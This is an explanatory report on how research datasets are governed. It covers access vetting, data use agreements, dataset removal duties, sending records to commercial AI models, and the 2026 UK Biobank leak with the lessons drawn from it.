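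NIH used this power in the Pesta case. It required Cleveland State to make sure that both Pesta and the Dutch service destroyed the data, and to explain how it trained its researchers. Pesta lost his tenured job. *Sharing data from clinical trials* (Sydes, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar approach at a British clinical trials unit, which usually makes its data sharing agreements with the applicant's institution.

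Pesta told NIH that the agency itself had said Fuerst didn't need to apply separately because he was Pesta's research assistant. Fuerst declined to be interviewed by the university's investigators, and Pesta couldn't tell them for certain whether Fuerst had copied the data from the computer in Pesta's home. The university had authority over Pesta, its employee, but not over Fuerst, who probably had the files too. A repository could reduce this gap by requiring each collaborator to apply through an institution that accepts responsibility for them.

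Cleveland State did little to prevent the misuse. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, submitted to the Supreme Court, Pesta's lawyer Kelly (2026) argues that the contract gave the university ultimate responsibility for protecting the data, yet nobody in its research office seems to have faced questions. Kelly has a strong incentive to spread the blame, but an institution's signature offers much less protection if the office that signs doesn't read the proposal.

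#### Affiliation and intent

A university post is very weak evidence of what its holder wants to do. Kevin Bird, a geneticist who complained to NIH about Pesta, told McIntire that scientific institutions "sort of assume good faith in people". Pesta got access under the affiliation rule, and similar rules would exclude many people with good reasons to see a dataset, such as the Human Rights Watch investigators who found children's photographs in LAION-5B.

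One reply is that affiliation is meant to show who will answer for the data if something goes wrong. It did this fairly well in Pesta's case, since NIH knew whom to contact and could punish him. On this view, it makes sense to let outsiders apply through an institution that will answer for them. The registered access model that Dyke and colleagues proposed for genomics lets a confirmed researcher vouch for someone else, and a university could sponsor an independent auditor in the same way. Sponsorship would add accountability only if the sponsor had something to lose when the auditor misused the data.

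### Committees that reach different decisions

A group that fails with one committee can look for another dataset or another applicant. UK Biobank refused Kirkegaard's group access, while NIH gave data to a professor working with the group. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because the professor had better credentials and disguised his purpose.

Refusal may be rare even where the review is thorough. Sydes and colleagues' unit asks for a detailed protocol and a statistical analysis plan, and considers the applicant's qualifications, funding and ethical approval. Of the 103 requests it logged between 2012 and 2014, it approved 80 and rejected four. Three of the rejected requests were part of a single application with scientific weaknesses, and the fourth was for data that wasn't ready. Most of the others were still under review. Refusals may be few because weak applicants stay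 away, or because reviewers improve weak proposals instead of rejecting them. Many of the requests came from inside the unit, which would also raise the approval rate.

Committees also differ in whose interests they represent. *Toward a Tiered Model to Share Clinical Trial Data and Samples* (Broes, Lacombe and colleagues, 2018) compares several arrangements for medical data. When the organisation that collected the data decides, applicants have no assurance that it is impartial. An independent gatekeeper prevents the data's owner from vetoing a request but costs more and can take longer. Donors can also decide for themselves, which requires a system to record and manage their preferences.

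Sydes and colleagues control access partly because they worry that unrestricted reanalysis could lead to public disagreement about what a trial showed, which might alarm patients. A team that reviews requests for its own data could use that reason to turn away a critic. The unit includes independent reviewers to balance those who know the study well. None of the 103 requests sought to replicate the original results, so they hardly tested the unit's impartiality towards critics.

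The EU gives decisions about a platform to the regulator of the country where the platform is established. That should make decisions about any one company more consistent, although it makes a few regulators responsible for many of the decisions. In the United States, NIH (2025) published a draft policy in December that would harmonise requirements for its controlled-access data. Neuroscientists objected that it treated too many kinds of data alike. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy* reports that the ABCD researchers proposed rules that vary with how identifiable the data is. Access to brain scans would then be less uniform but would better match the risk to privacy. However, rules based on identifiability would not account for the harm in the ABCD case, where nobody was identified.

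### When judging a purpose becomes judging a viewpoint

NIH discourages "stigmatizing research", which it describes as research that could promote negative stereotypes or cause social harm. A committee applying such a rule has to predict what a study might conclude and how people would use it. In a 2024 law review article, Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the US communications regulator, compared NIH's position to the persecution of Galileo. In *The Activist Veto*, written for the National Association of Scholars, a US academic group, Jerrard (2026) calls the reaction to the ABCD report an "activist outcry to censor such data".

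Kelly complains more specifically that NIH punished Pesta under one approval for work that another had permitted. Pesta's September 2018 request listed intelligence as a trait of interest and proposed separate analyses of White and African American samples. NIH approved it, and a university official later acknowledged under oath that the approval allowed research of the kind Pesta did. NIH nevertheless found that a paper from the project went beyond the July request, "regardless of what was proposed in other research projects".

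This is the weakest part of the case against Pesta. A committee that read the September request carefully could have asked what he meant to do with the comparison. But the request presented the project as a test of how well polygenic scores work in different populations, which is an ordinary question in medical genetics. It did not mention the cause of differences in average intelligence. NIH's other findings didn't depend on the subject of the research, since uploading children's DNA data to an unapproved server would have broken the contract even in a study of asthma.

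The Sixth Circuit took the same view of his dismissal. Members of the university's investigating committee had exchanged emails about calling the research unethical, which Kelly presents as proof of bias. The judges noted that the committee left much of this language out of its report. They found no evidence that the paper's content had motivated the dismissal, and concluded that the university would have fired him for the violations regardless.

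A repository can therefore enforce its procedures without ruling on anyone's conclusions. The judgment does not settle the harder question of whether a committee should refuse an honest application to study race and intelligence. Pesta's collaborators expected a refusal, so they disguised their purpose.

Rules on stigmatising research can also change with the government. McIntire reports that NIH revised the access guidelines for a large genetic database within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, removing skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatising research. A study that the old wording would have ruled out might now be approved, although the participants' expectations have not changed.

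The participants' consent is a steadier basis for a decision. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to health research in the public interest, so its committee can ask whether a project is health research before considering whether its likely conclusions are offensive. The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) likewise objects that the misuse of the ABCD data violated a basic expectation of the families who took part. People will disagree about what "the public interest" means, but the committee is interpreting a promise made to the volunteers, which applicants can read before they apply.

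Committees can also judge whether the data can answer the research question. The Philadelphia records contained almost nothing about family income, schools or neighbourhoods, so researchers could not use them to separate genetic causes of a difference in test scores from social ones. The same objection would apply to a researcher who wanted to use the records to prove that genes play no part.

Consent is much less help with scraped text and images. The people in CommonPool never agreed to any kind of research, so a vetting committee would have no terms of consent to check applications against. It would have to decide for itself which purposes were acceptable, and would be more open to accusations of judging viewpoints. Donated voices and chat logs are closer to the medical case, provided that the collectors told donors what the data was for.

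## What access terms forbid and how far they can be enforced

Once a user has gained access, whether by committee approval or by filling in a form, the publisher depends largely on the user's promises in the data use agreement. Most agreements contain similar clauses, but the wording varies, and some publishers omit clauses that others treat as essential.

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent access agreement for data from a heart-health app. The dataset contains step counts, heart rates, sleep, workouts, and answers to questions about illness, diet and mood from 11,894 people, some of whom used the app for more than ten years. They agreed to share their data with qualified researchers worldwide. About 5,000 others did not, so Stanford University, which ran the study, keeps their records private. To download the shared data, a user registers on Harvard Dataverse,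 a research data archive, and clicks to accept the agreement. The paper mentions no check of qualifications, so users apparently decide for themselves whether they qualify.

### What each clause is meant to stop

The table compares the OpenMHC terms, as Schuetz and colleagues summarise them, with PhysioNet's agreement for hospital records.

| Clause | Terms | Unwanted use | How a breach might come to light |
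|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | OpenMHC: personal, non-commercial research. PhysioNet: lawful scientific research | A company builds a product on the data | The company names the dataset in a paper or an advertisement |
| No re-identification | Both forbid any attempt | A user looks for an acquaintance or a public figure | The user publishes the result or boasts about it |
| No redistribution | Both forbid sharing without permission | Users put copies online or pass them round a laboratory | Someone finds a public copy; private ones stay hidden |
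| Security | PhysioNet: "reasonable and prudent care" | Thieves take the files, or a user posts them by mistake | The files appear online, or the user owns up |
| Reporting | Both require users to report identifying information they find | Users ignore a name that the software missed | Another user reports the same passage |
| Deletion | OpenMHC: Stanford may demand all copies back after a violation. PhysioNet: none | Users keep files they no longer have permission to use | A former user publishes new results |

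Almost all these breaches are discovered only if the user does something in public or admits to the breach. For example, if a company trained a fitness product on OpenMHC without disclosing it, Stanford would have no evidence to find.

The ban on commercial use is also unclear in some cases. A scientist at a company that sells watches could write a purely academic paper using OpenMHC, and the company could still learn from it how to improve its products. Two members of the OpenMHC team list Google among their affiliations, so the same person may do both academic and company research.

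OpenMHC users may not use the data for diagnosis or patient care. This clause protects people outside the dataset. The participants reported their own illnesses, and 77 per cent are male and 82 per cent white, so a diagnostic tool built from their records might work badly for other patients.

Purpose clauses become harder to follow when developers combine datasets. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* describes developers who train a single model on old clinical recordings, research data and new commercial data from headsets. Each agreement still applies to its own dataset, but nobody can remove that dataset from the finished model. In practice, the strictest agreement should therefore govern the whole model, but a developer who has collected a dozen datasets may not know which agreement is strictest.

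#### Identifying people, on purpose or by accident

A ban on attempts to identify people concerns the user's intentions, which a publisher can't observe. Someone who knows that a colleague ran a marathon on a certain Sunday could search OpenMHC for a four-hour workout on that date. Stanford made this harder by shifting each participant's dates by a random number of whole weeks, so the marathon would still appear on a Sunday, but probably a different one. The ban is still needed because the shift doesn't hide other identifying details, such as an unusual combination of illnesses and exercise habits.

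MRC Uganda's *UMIC data access agreement*, which covers medical research data, forbids users to link the data with other information in a way that could identify the donors, even if they have permission to use that other information. This clause is easier to apply because linking two tables leaves traces in a researcher's code, and an investigator can recognise it without guessing at motives.

A ban on attempts to re-identify people may not clearly cover an AI agent that names someone while summarising records, because its user may not have attempted anything. OpenMHC's terms cover this case better because they require users to report any re-identification immediately, which would include accidental ones.

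The reporting clause also means that users help check the data. Nobody can tell whether a user noticed a leftover name and didn't report it, but most users have no reason to hide it. Someone who went looking for identifying details does, because reporting them would mean admitting to a forbidden search. A publisher who wants these reports too could promise not to punish users who report promptly and share the details with no one else.

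#### Copies, audits and penalties

OpenMHC users may not even pass on the download link, so each colleague has to register. BALSA, a library of brain imaging data, has looser terms for a collection from Harvard, which users may redistribute under the same terms if their ethics committee agrees. This is convenient for collaborators, but Harvard may lose track of who has the data. If a copy of OpenMHC appeared online, Stanford would know that someone had broken its stricter terms but might not know who, unless the files carried marks specific to each user, like those Mozilla Data Collective has announced.

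PhysioNet's ten clauses do not require users to delete anything. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue afterwards, so a former user may still hold the X-rays but may not share them or try to identify the patients. Stanford can require users to return every copy, but in Schuetz and colleagues' summary, only if they break the rules. Participants can withdraw from the study at any time, but the summary includes no requirement that users delete a withdrawn participant's records.

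An audit clause, which would let the publisher inspect a user's computers or records, is the only clause that could uncover a breach the user keeps private. PhysioNet's agreement has none, and Schuetz and colleagues mention none for OpenMHC. Even with one, a publisher with thousands of users could inspect very few of them, and someone working on a laptop at home might reasonably object to an inspection.

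The usual penalty is loss of access, as in the Harvard terms on BALSA. This has little effect on someone who already has the files, unless they want something else from the same publisher. NIH's penalties, such as Pesta's suspension, matter more because NIH controls so many datasets.

### The duty to follow removals

The Stack is a collection of source code that developers had made public on GitHub. BigCode, an open research project, released it in 2022 for training models that write code. The files may contain email addresses and access keys, and developers can ask BigCode to remove their code.

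Unlike OpenMHC, BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* requires users to update their own copy to the most recent usable version, so that such removals reach copies people already have. Users agree to this when they click to get access, and BigCode undertakes to email them when that version changes. Users who share the dataset must attach the terms and have the next person accept them.

This arrangement only works if the maintainers keep publishing new versions. On its *Datasets* Q&A page, BigCode plans to update the collection every three months, though the schedule could vary with the number of requests. Version 1.2 took account of removal requests made up to 9 February 2023. The next version in BigCode's changelog, 1.3, removed code whose owners had asked before 29 July 2026. A developer who asked in March 2023 waited more than three years for a new version of this collection, and in the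 meantime users could keep training on that developer's code without breaking their promise.

The terms also tell users to check a discussion thread for the current version. lvwerra opened the thread, *Latest version of The Stack*, for BigCode to announce new versions, but it lists none. The only reply was from a user describing their own edition, a reduced copy of The Stack with new code added. That edition may well contain files that BigCode later removed.

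The terms of The Stack v2, the larger second edition, also require users to update their copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's page, arborelia, a developer whose code was in the collection, alleged that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 even though version 2.1 had removed that code. If this one person's account is right, Hugging Face was still offering a version that users had promised to replace. Another user, who was training models on the dataset, replied that they would leave the developer's code out.

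The second edition also gave some control to an outside organisation, Software Heritage, which archives public software. The dataset listed identifiers for the files, and the code itself came from the archive. BigCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* required anyone downloading in bulk to have an agreement with Software Heritage and with INRIA, a French research institute. Software Heritage could in principle refuse someone who ignored removals.

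The third edition of The Stack, published by Hugging Face in 2026, contains the code itself. This makes it much easier for researchers to use, but once they have downloaded it, they can keep using it without anyone's cooperation. In its description of the training set, Hugging Face promises to remove opted-out code before each new release, but does not say that users must switch to that release. The licence mainly requires them to credit the source. *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face's page for the full collection, warns that the files may contain unmasked email addresses, passwords and other personal data, and leaves users to mask this data in anything they make from the collection.

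BigCode's earlier terms also cover what happens if the maintainers stop maintaining the dataset. BigCode then plans to stop distributing it in its current form and to change the terms to rule out further uses, including training new language models. It is doubtful whether the changed terms would bind people who accepted the old ones. Still, such a plan would help with abandoned datasets whose owners no longer answer requests, and few publishers seem to have one.

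Removal is harder for chat logs than for code because people first have to show which conversations are theirs. BigCode can check whether someone owns a GitHub repository. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of one million conversations with 25 language models, collected through public websites from 210,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An IP address is poor evidence of who typed something, since it may change from month to month or be shared by a household. A clause that obliges users to follow removals doesn't help someone who can't get a removal accepted.

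### Sending records to a commercial model

A researcher who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot sends them to the company that runs it. The company may keep the text in its logs, use it to train its next model or let staff read it. The researcher may see this as using a tool rather than sharing data, so data providers need to explain how an older ban on redistribution applies to chatbots.

In April 2023, PhysioNet told users in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* that the data use agreement prohibits sending hospital records to companies such as OpenAI through their APIs, or using the records in ChatGPT. It suggested alternatives, including a Microsoft service that offers the same models, which researchers could use if they opted out of human review.

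PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommends any company and strongly advises researchers to run models on their own machines. Those who use an outside service must make sure the company stores none of the data, and should check that it doesn't train on the data or let staff review it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a company may still log or temporarily store the text while processing it. PhysioNet says researchers should not use a service if they can't fully verify what it does.

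The guidance is hard to apply consistently because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through such interfaces, then gives conditions for doing so. The most sensible reading is that a service that keeps no data is more like a rented computer than a new recipient. But researchers can rarely inspect a cloud company's logs, and PhysioNet acknowledges that it can't verify outside services either. Taken literally, the last condition would exclude most outside services.

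PhysioNet can notice some breaches because researchers usually name the model they used when they publish. The paper won't show which privacy settings they chose, but PhysioNet can ask them. It can't do this when someone uses a chatbot to tidy up a table and never mentions it.

For genetic data, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds users that they may not share controlled-access data, or anything derived from it, with public AI tools. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* says that users may pass the data only to people or organisations they named in their access request. This rule is clearer than PhysioNet's because it depends on a list that NIH has approved rather than on how a company handles its logs.

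OpenMHC shows why publishers should decide before release whether users may send the data to an outside company's model. Schuetz and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models on their own benchmark through Google's online interface. An outside researcher who downloads the dataset to repeat that test may not distribute any part of the data without Stanford's written permission. A cautious researcher would ask Stanford first if the test meant sending participants' records to Google.

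### Sharing a trained model

A model memorises training data when it retains the data closely enough for someone to extract it, as with the Stable Diffusion images that closely matched training pictures. Models can also retain facts about people without repeating text verbatim. Some models in Wen and Li's tests named people without searching the web, so they must have learned about them in training. Those people had public profiles, which makes them easier to learn about than patients in a hospital dataset.

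Someone who shares a model may also share some of the data it was trained on. In response, NIH banned researchers in March 2025 from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories. The ban also covers the models' parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence*, an American university's summary for its staff, adds that researchers need NIH's approval to train such a model and may not keep it after the project closes.

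In a request for public comments, NIH described the ban as a temporary pause and asked how researchers could protect the data while developing these tools. It acknowledged that researchers had already developed techniques to reduce leaks. The pause is cautious, but if NIH had allowed the models' release and later found that they leaked data, it could not have recalled them. The pause covers only generative models, so a model that takes a genome and outputs a single risk score seems to fall outside it, though NIH's general rule on derived data might still apply.

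In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any model they derive from the hospital records as sensitive and, if they share it, to do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original records. Other researchers can then check and reuse the model, but only after the same vetting. This prevents people from avoiding the vetting by downloading a model instead of the records.

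OpenMHC lets users train generative models only if nobody can obtain or recreate the data from the models. Schuetz and colleagues have themselves published models on Hugging Face. The rule allows more useful work than NIH's, but it's difficult to know whether a model meets it. A researcher may fail to extract any records, but a better method may succeed next year. A publisher who adopts such a rule should specify which tests a model has to pass, or careful researchers will hesitate while others assume that their models are safe.

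A breach is easy to spot when someone uploads a model to a public site and names the dataset in its description. If they don't name it, the dataset's publisher may have no proof unless the model reproduces something recognisable from the data.

#### Does deletion reach the weights?

Most deletion clauses cover only the data. The Stack's terms, for example, require users to update their copy of the dataset but not to retrain their models. The developer who complained about version 2.0.1 also objected that StarCoder2, BigCode's own code-writing model, had been trained on that version. Even if that is true, it may not breach the terms, because a user can replace the dataset and keep using a model trained on the old version.

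Stanford has the right to demand "all copies" of OpenMHC, but it is similarly unclear whether this covers models trained on the data. A model is arguably not a copy if nobody can recover the data from it. If someone can, the user has already broken the rule on generative models.

NIH's rule does cover the model's weights, because researchers have to give up the whole model when the project ends. This is a crude solution, since a model that took months to train is lost along with whatever it memorised. It also doesn't help a participant who withdraws while the project is running. The most reliable way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their records, and few developers would do that for each request. A publisher could instead require users to leave out removed records the next time they train. This would cost less and would still prevent those records from being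 used in one new model after another.

### Who the terms bind

A contract generally binds the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads the third edition of The Stack under its public licence has promised nothing about the people whose details appear in the code. The licence grants permission on conditions that mostly concern credit. In any case, the publisher often doesn't own the rights in scraped material, and it can't use copyright to impose conditions on the use of a stranger's email address.

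If an OpenMHC user breaks the specific promises they made to Stanford, Stanford can point to the recorded acceptance, but it may have only an unverified name and an email address to identify them. PhysioNet has checked who its users are, but its licence is between the person requesting the data and a laboratory at MIT, so the user's employer is not bound by it. If a doctor broke the licence, the laboratory could complain to the doctor's hospital, but the hospital would not be in breach.

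Under MRC Uganda's agreement, the researcher and the institution both promise to use the data only for the planned analysis, so the publisher can hold the institution responsible too. However, the Pesta case showed that some institutions sign without paying much attention.

Access terms don't help much once the data reaches a third party. Suppose an OpenMHC user leaves the files on an open server, and a stranger who never registered or agreed to the terms downloads them. Stanford can hold the user to the agreement, but it usually has no contract with the stranger. To have the stranger's copy removed, it would have to rely on privacy law or on the rules of the website hosting the copy.

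The Stack's requirement to pass on the terms is meant to bind later recipients. It works if everyone who shares the dataset complies, but once someone posts a copy without the terms, others can download it without agreeing to them. People repeatedly posted such copies of MS-Celeb-1M. Requiring everyone to register with the original publisher, as Stanford does, avoids this problem for honest users and makes unauthorised copies easier to recognise.

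### Behavioural-use licences and people who ignore them

Some developers let anyone download a model or dataset under a behavioural-use licence, which lists things that nobody may do with it. BigCode's *How we manage IP* describes one family of these licences, OpenRAIL, which allows free use and redistribution of a model but restricts particular uses on ethical or technical grounds. BigCode applies such a licence to its models, while The Stack has its own terms. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, reproduces an OpenRAIL licence from BigScience, another open research project. That licence also covers models derived from the original, and gives racial discrimination and the misuse of sensitive information as examples of the risks of AI.

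For personal data, such a licence could forbid uses that don't involve re-identification, such as cloning a donor's voice or ranking job applicants by their accent. It also doesn't require a committee to review applications. One objection is that bad actors ignore licence terms. A licence won't deter someone who already risks prison by cloning voices to defraud people.

That objection is right about fraudsters, but they are a minority of users. A company's lawyers may refuse to let engineers train a product on data marked for research only. A university doesn't want to lose access to other datasets, and a journal may question a paper that used data without permission. *Harm or Humor*, for example, withheld another team's images because of an access agreement.

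The history of MS-Celeb-1M is evidence that terms can also fail to influence users. Microsoft banned commercial use, yet most of the model collections that Peng and colleagues found on GitHub carried licences permitting it. Most of the owners were not hiding. Some may never have seen the terms, and others probably saw no sign that Microsoft would enforce them. Terms can influence respectable users only if those users read them and think someone cares whether they are followed.

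Terms also provide grounds for action after a breach. A website that receives a complaint about a dataset can act more readily if the person who uploaded it had promised not to share it. In the Pesta case, specific breaches gave NIH grounds to suspend him and the university grounds to dismiss him. A complaint that his research was offensive would have been a much weaker basis for either penalty.

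Vague terms deter careful users more than careless ones. A careful company may decline to examine a dataset for privacy problems because its lawyers can't tell whether that counts as non-commercial research, while a careless one goes ahead without reading the terms. Publishers can reduce this problem by prohibiting specific acts, such as uploading a file to an outside server, instead of "misuse" in general. A researcher can easily tell whether they have done this, and so can an employer who has to investigate.

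## After approval: leaks, recall and the move to controlled platforms

UK Biobank had most of the protections described so far. It checked researchers' backgrounds, approved each project, and had their institutions sign a contract that banned sharing and required deletion. In April 2026 it still found its volunteers' health records advertised for sale on a Chinese shopping site. A report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026) describes how the records got out and what the charity plans to change. All five committee members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, so this is largely the charity's account of its own failure, but it is detailed and includes some embarrassing figures.

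### From downloads to a cloud platform

From 2012, UK Biobank let researchers download de-identified records and analyse them on their own computers. Their institutions signed a three-year contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, which required them to delete the records when the project ended. At first each project received only the data it needed to test a particular idea. From about 2016, when genetic data became available, UK Biobank also gave out broader datasets for exploratory research, and applications from abroad rose substantially. By mid-2024 it had provided downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

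UK Biobank built its cloud platform mainly because some of its files had become too big to send. A programme to sequence the whole genomes of all 500,000 volunteers was producing petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. The genome sequences stayed on the platform, but researchers could still download almost everything else, including diagnoses and answers to questionnaires.

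In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default. New projects had to work there, and existing ones could not download more records without an exemption. About 3,000 projects could keep the copies they already had until their contracts ended. By the end of August, UK Biobank had marked its own files as non-downloadable in every project's workspace.

This block didn't cover files that users had made themselves. The platform let users download those because scientists need graphs and statistics to publish their papers. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows users to take out only summary results and forbids them to take out records of individuals, but nobody inspected the files. A user could open the records, alter them slightly, save them as a new file and download it as if it were a research result.

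UK Biobank knew the platform needed an output check. It began writing a specification for one in March 2025, and it had agreed with NHS England that family doctors' records would not go on the platform until the check was working. Before the listings appeared, UK Biobank had announced that it would start looking for a supplier in early 2026. In April 2025, medConfidential (2025), a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, told UK Biobank that it had seen a letter in which some of the platform's users warned that data could be exported. UK Biobank kept the platform open in the meantime and relied on training and the contract.

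### Records published by accident

Many journals ask researchers to publish the computer code behind their results. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder to GitHub may upload the volunteers' records along with the code. Other people can copy the folder before anyone notices the mistake.

The *Guardian* found that UK Biobank health data had been accidentally published online on dozens of occasions, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank first found records on a code-sharing site in 2022. It has since made data security training compulsory, built a tool that researchers can use to check their code, and set up automated searches of code-sharing sites. medConfidential puts the number of postings above 500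 in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* and claims that UK Biobank admits this privately. UK Biobank's committee discussed the problem but published no total.

Vetting does little to prevent these accidents, because a researcher with a real post, an approved project and good intentions can still upload the wrong folder. The committee prefers to keep the records only on the platform, so that a folder uploaded by mistake from a researcher's laptop could contain code but not the data.

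### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, someone who asked to remain anonymous, apparently a researcher in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data was for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned site where people sell things to each other. UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download free. Three appeared to offer records of individuals, and one of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers.

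The analysts could trace the records from very small samples, in two cases just a seller's screenshots. Researchers receive code numbers in place of names, and UK Biobank can look up which project received a given set of numbers. The numbers work much like a watermark, although they identify a project rather than a person.

UK Biobank wrote to the hospitals concerned, and two of them gave similar explanations. The Second Xiangya Hospital said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported data and offered it for sale. Tongji Hospital said that a temporary employee had done the same through a registered researcher's account.

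In the third case, a screenshot in the listing showed code numbers that belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The head of that project contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer. UK Biobank then traced the dataset to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has established how the Beijing numbers got into the listing.

UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals told it. If they are right, the sellers got past several checks.

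| Stage | Check in place | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting users | Background checks on every registered researcher | Unregistered people used colleagues' accounts |
| Confirming who has access | Institutions report every year that all users are registered | The report depends on the institution knowing about borrowed accounts |
| Taking files out | A block on the original files, and a rule against exporting altered copies | Nobody inspected files that users had made |
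| Monitoring the platform | The operator flags unusual downloads afterwards | UK Biobank learned of the exports from a tip-off |
| Searching for leaks | A contractor watches the internet and dark web | It missed public advertisements that named UK Biobank |

The vetting may have been sound. UK Biobank had checked the account holders, but the platform could not detect that someone else was using their accounts. UK Biobank has added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This helps against stolen passwords, but a researcher who lends an account can also pass on the second code.

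Once UK Biobank had the evidence, it could act under the contract. It banned the hospitals it had identified as sources and demanded that the Second Xiangya project delete all its data, including older downloads. Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved.

#### Did anyone buy the data?

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Ian Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) attributes this belief to the "vendor", apparently meaning Alibaba. There is no evidence of a sale, but Alibaba may not have been able to see one. Xianyu does not deliver data, so a seller has to send it another way, such as through an online storage service, and the buyer and seller could also arrange payment privately.

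A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public summary statistics, and the fifth contained records of individuals. The head of the Beijing project also obtained a dataset while investigating. The sellers were evidently willing to hand over data, so someone with worse motives could presumably have obtained it too.

### Why it took a tip-off

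An independent risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales. UK Biobank had missed the advertisements even though they were on a public site and mentioned it by name. This makes its earlier searches, such as the one after the 2024 race-science allegations, less reassuring, because a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places or in the wrong language.

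Alibaba now searches automatically for listings that refer to UK Biobank and removes them. This will deal with careless sellers, but others can leave out the name or use a nickname that buyers recognise. Code-sharing sites are easier to search because the leaked file itself is visible, and software can look for UK Biobank's code numbers or column headings. Neither method can find a copy that one researcher emails to another.

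The platform's activity logs are another source of evidence. UK Biobank has begun reviewing archived logs dating back to mid-2024, although they may be incomplete. Logs can show that an account downloaded an unusually large file at three in the morning. They are less useful for detecting a user who takes out a modest file each week, because any productive researcher would do the same. They also don't cover what people did with records they downloaded before 2024.

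The committee recommended a dedicated security team to look for misuse. Making it easy and safe for researchers to report it might also help, since the only warning about the listings came from someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Calling back the copies

Closing the gap in the platform does not protect records that researchers had already downloaded with permission. Before August 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download data. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired have not confirmed that they deleted it. Another 200 or so have exemptions from the 2024 restriction, most of which run until the end of 2026. With that many holders, even a small risk of a leak at each one creates a much larger risk overall, as the earlier leak calculation showed.

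If the 700 are all among the 1,500, as medConfidential assumes, almost half the institutions have not confirmed deletion. Some probably deleted the data without filling in the form, and in other cases the researcher responsible may have left. But UK Biobank cannot tell these institutions apart from ones that still have the files.

A signed confirmation does not prove that every copy of the data has been deleted. The head of the Second Xiangya project has confirmed deletion, but this is only a statement from the institution where the leak occurred. UK Biobank's contract, unlike PhysioNet's agreement, lets it audit recipients, and the committee wants it to do so where the risk seems highest. Auditors can inspect a university's servers, but they are unlikely to find a copy on a former student's memory stick.

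Control of access to the platform gives UK Biobank a better way to persuade researchers and institutions to comply. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, the charity's chief executive announced that it would readmit only people and institutions that had met all their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects (Collins, 2026). A university with many active projects therefore has a strong reason to press a retired professor about old files. The rule gives no such reason to an institution that no longer uses UK Biobank, and it can exclude careful researchers because of a colleague's neglect. In April 2026, about 1,200 other projects were still entitled to their downloads, the last of them until April 2027.

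#### What the volunteers did

Murray announced the incident in Parliament on 23 April, and UK Biobank put a notice on its website the same day. UK Biobank took until 7 May to send individual emails and letters to about 425,000 people, which the committee found too slow. Volunteers who first heard the news from the media were the most upset, and the tone of their messages improved after UK Biobank wrote to them.

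By 22 May, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw, fewer than one in 1,500 of those contacted. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 of the requests, nine people had changed their minds, and 109 had not yet decided. For comparison, 166 people withdrew after earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data, and 31 after reports about insurance companies.

These figures suggest that most volunteers still support the research, or at least that few objected strongly enough to leave. They are weaker evidence that people found the risk acceptable. Withdrawing could not bring back copies that had already leaked, so a worried volunteer had little to gain. About 57,000 of the original volunteers had died and could not withdraw.

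### The Five Safes

UK Biobank describes its protections using the Five Safes, a framework that grew from work at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. The framework divides the decision to give someone data into five parts: the data, the project, the people, the setting they work in, and the outputs they take away. As in the Ontario method, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another.

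The table compares UK Biobank's description of its approach with that of Our Future Health, another large British health study. Our Future Health's description comes from *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*.

| Part | UK Biobank | Our Future Health |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | De-identified | De-identified and securely stored |
| Safe projects | Approved health research in the public interest | An independent board reviews every project |
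| Safe people | Vetted researchers | Checks on researchers, their organisations and their countries |
| Safe settings | A contract with strict security requirements | Access only in secure computing environments |
| Safe outputs | Review of researchers' publications | An "airlock" for files leaving the platform |

The first three rows are similar. In the last two, UK Biobank relied on promises and on inspection afterwards. medConfidential points out that the official definitions require a setting that prevents unauthorised use, and require outputs to be screened and approved. Reviewing publications can't replace these controls, because it happens months after the files have left the platform and because people who sell data don't publish papers that could be reviewed.

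UK Biobank's committee explains that suitable platforms did not exist in 2012, so the charity relied on vetting and contracts instead. This is a fair defence of the original choice, but it does not explain why UK Biobank still had no output check two years after it made its platform the default.

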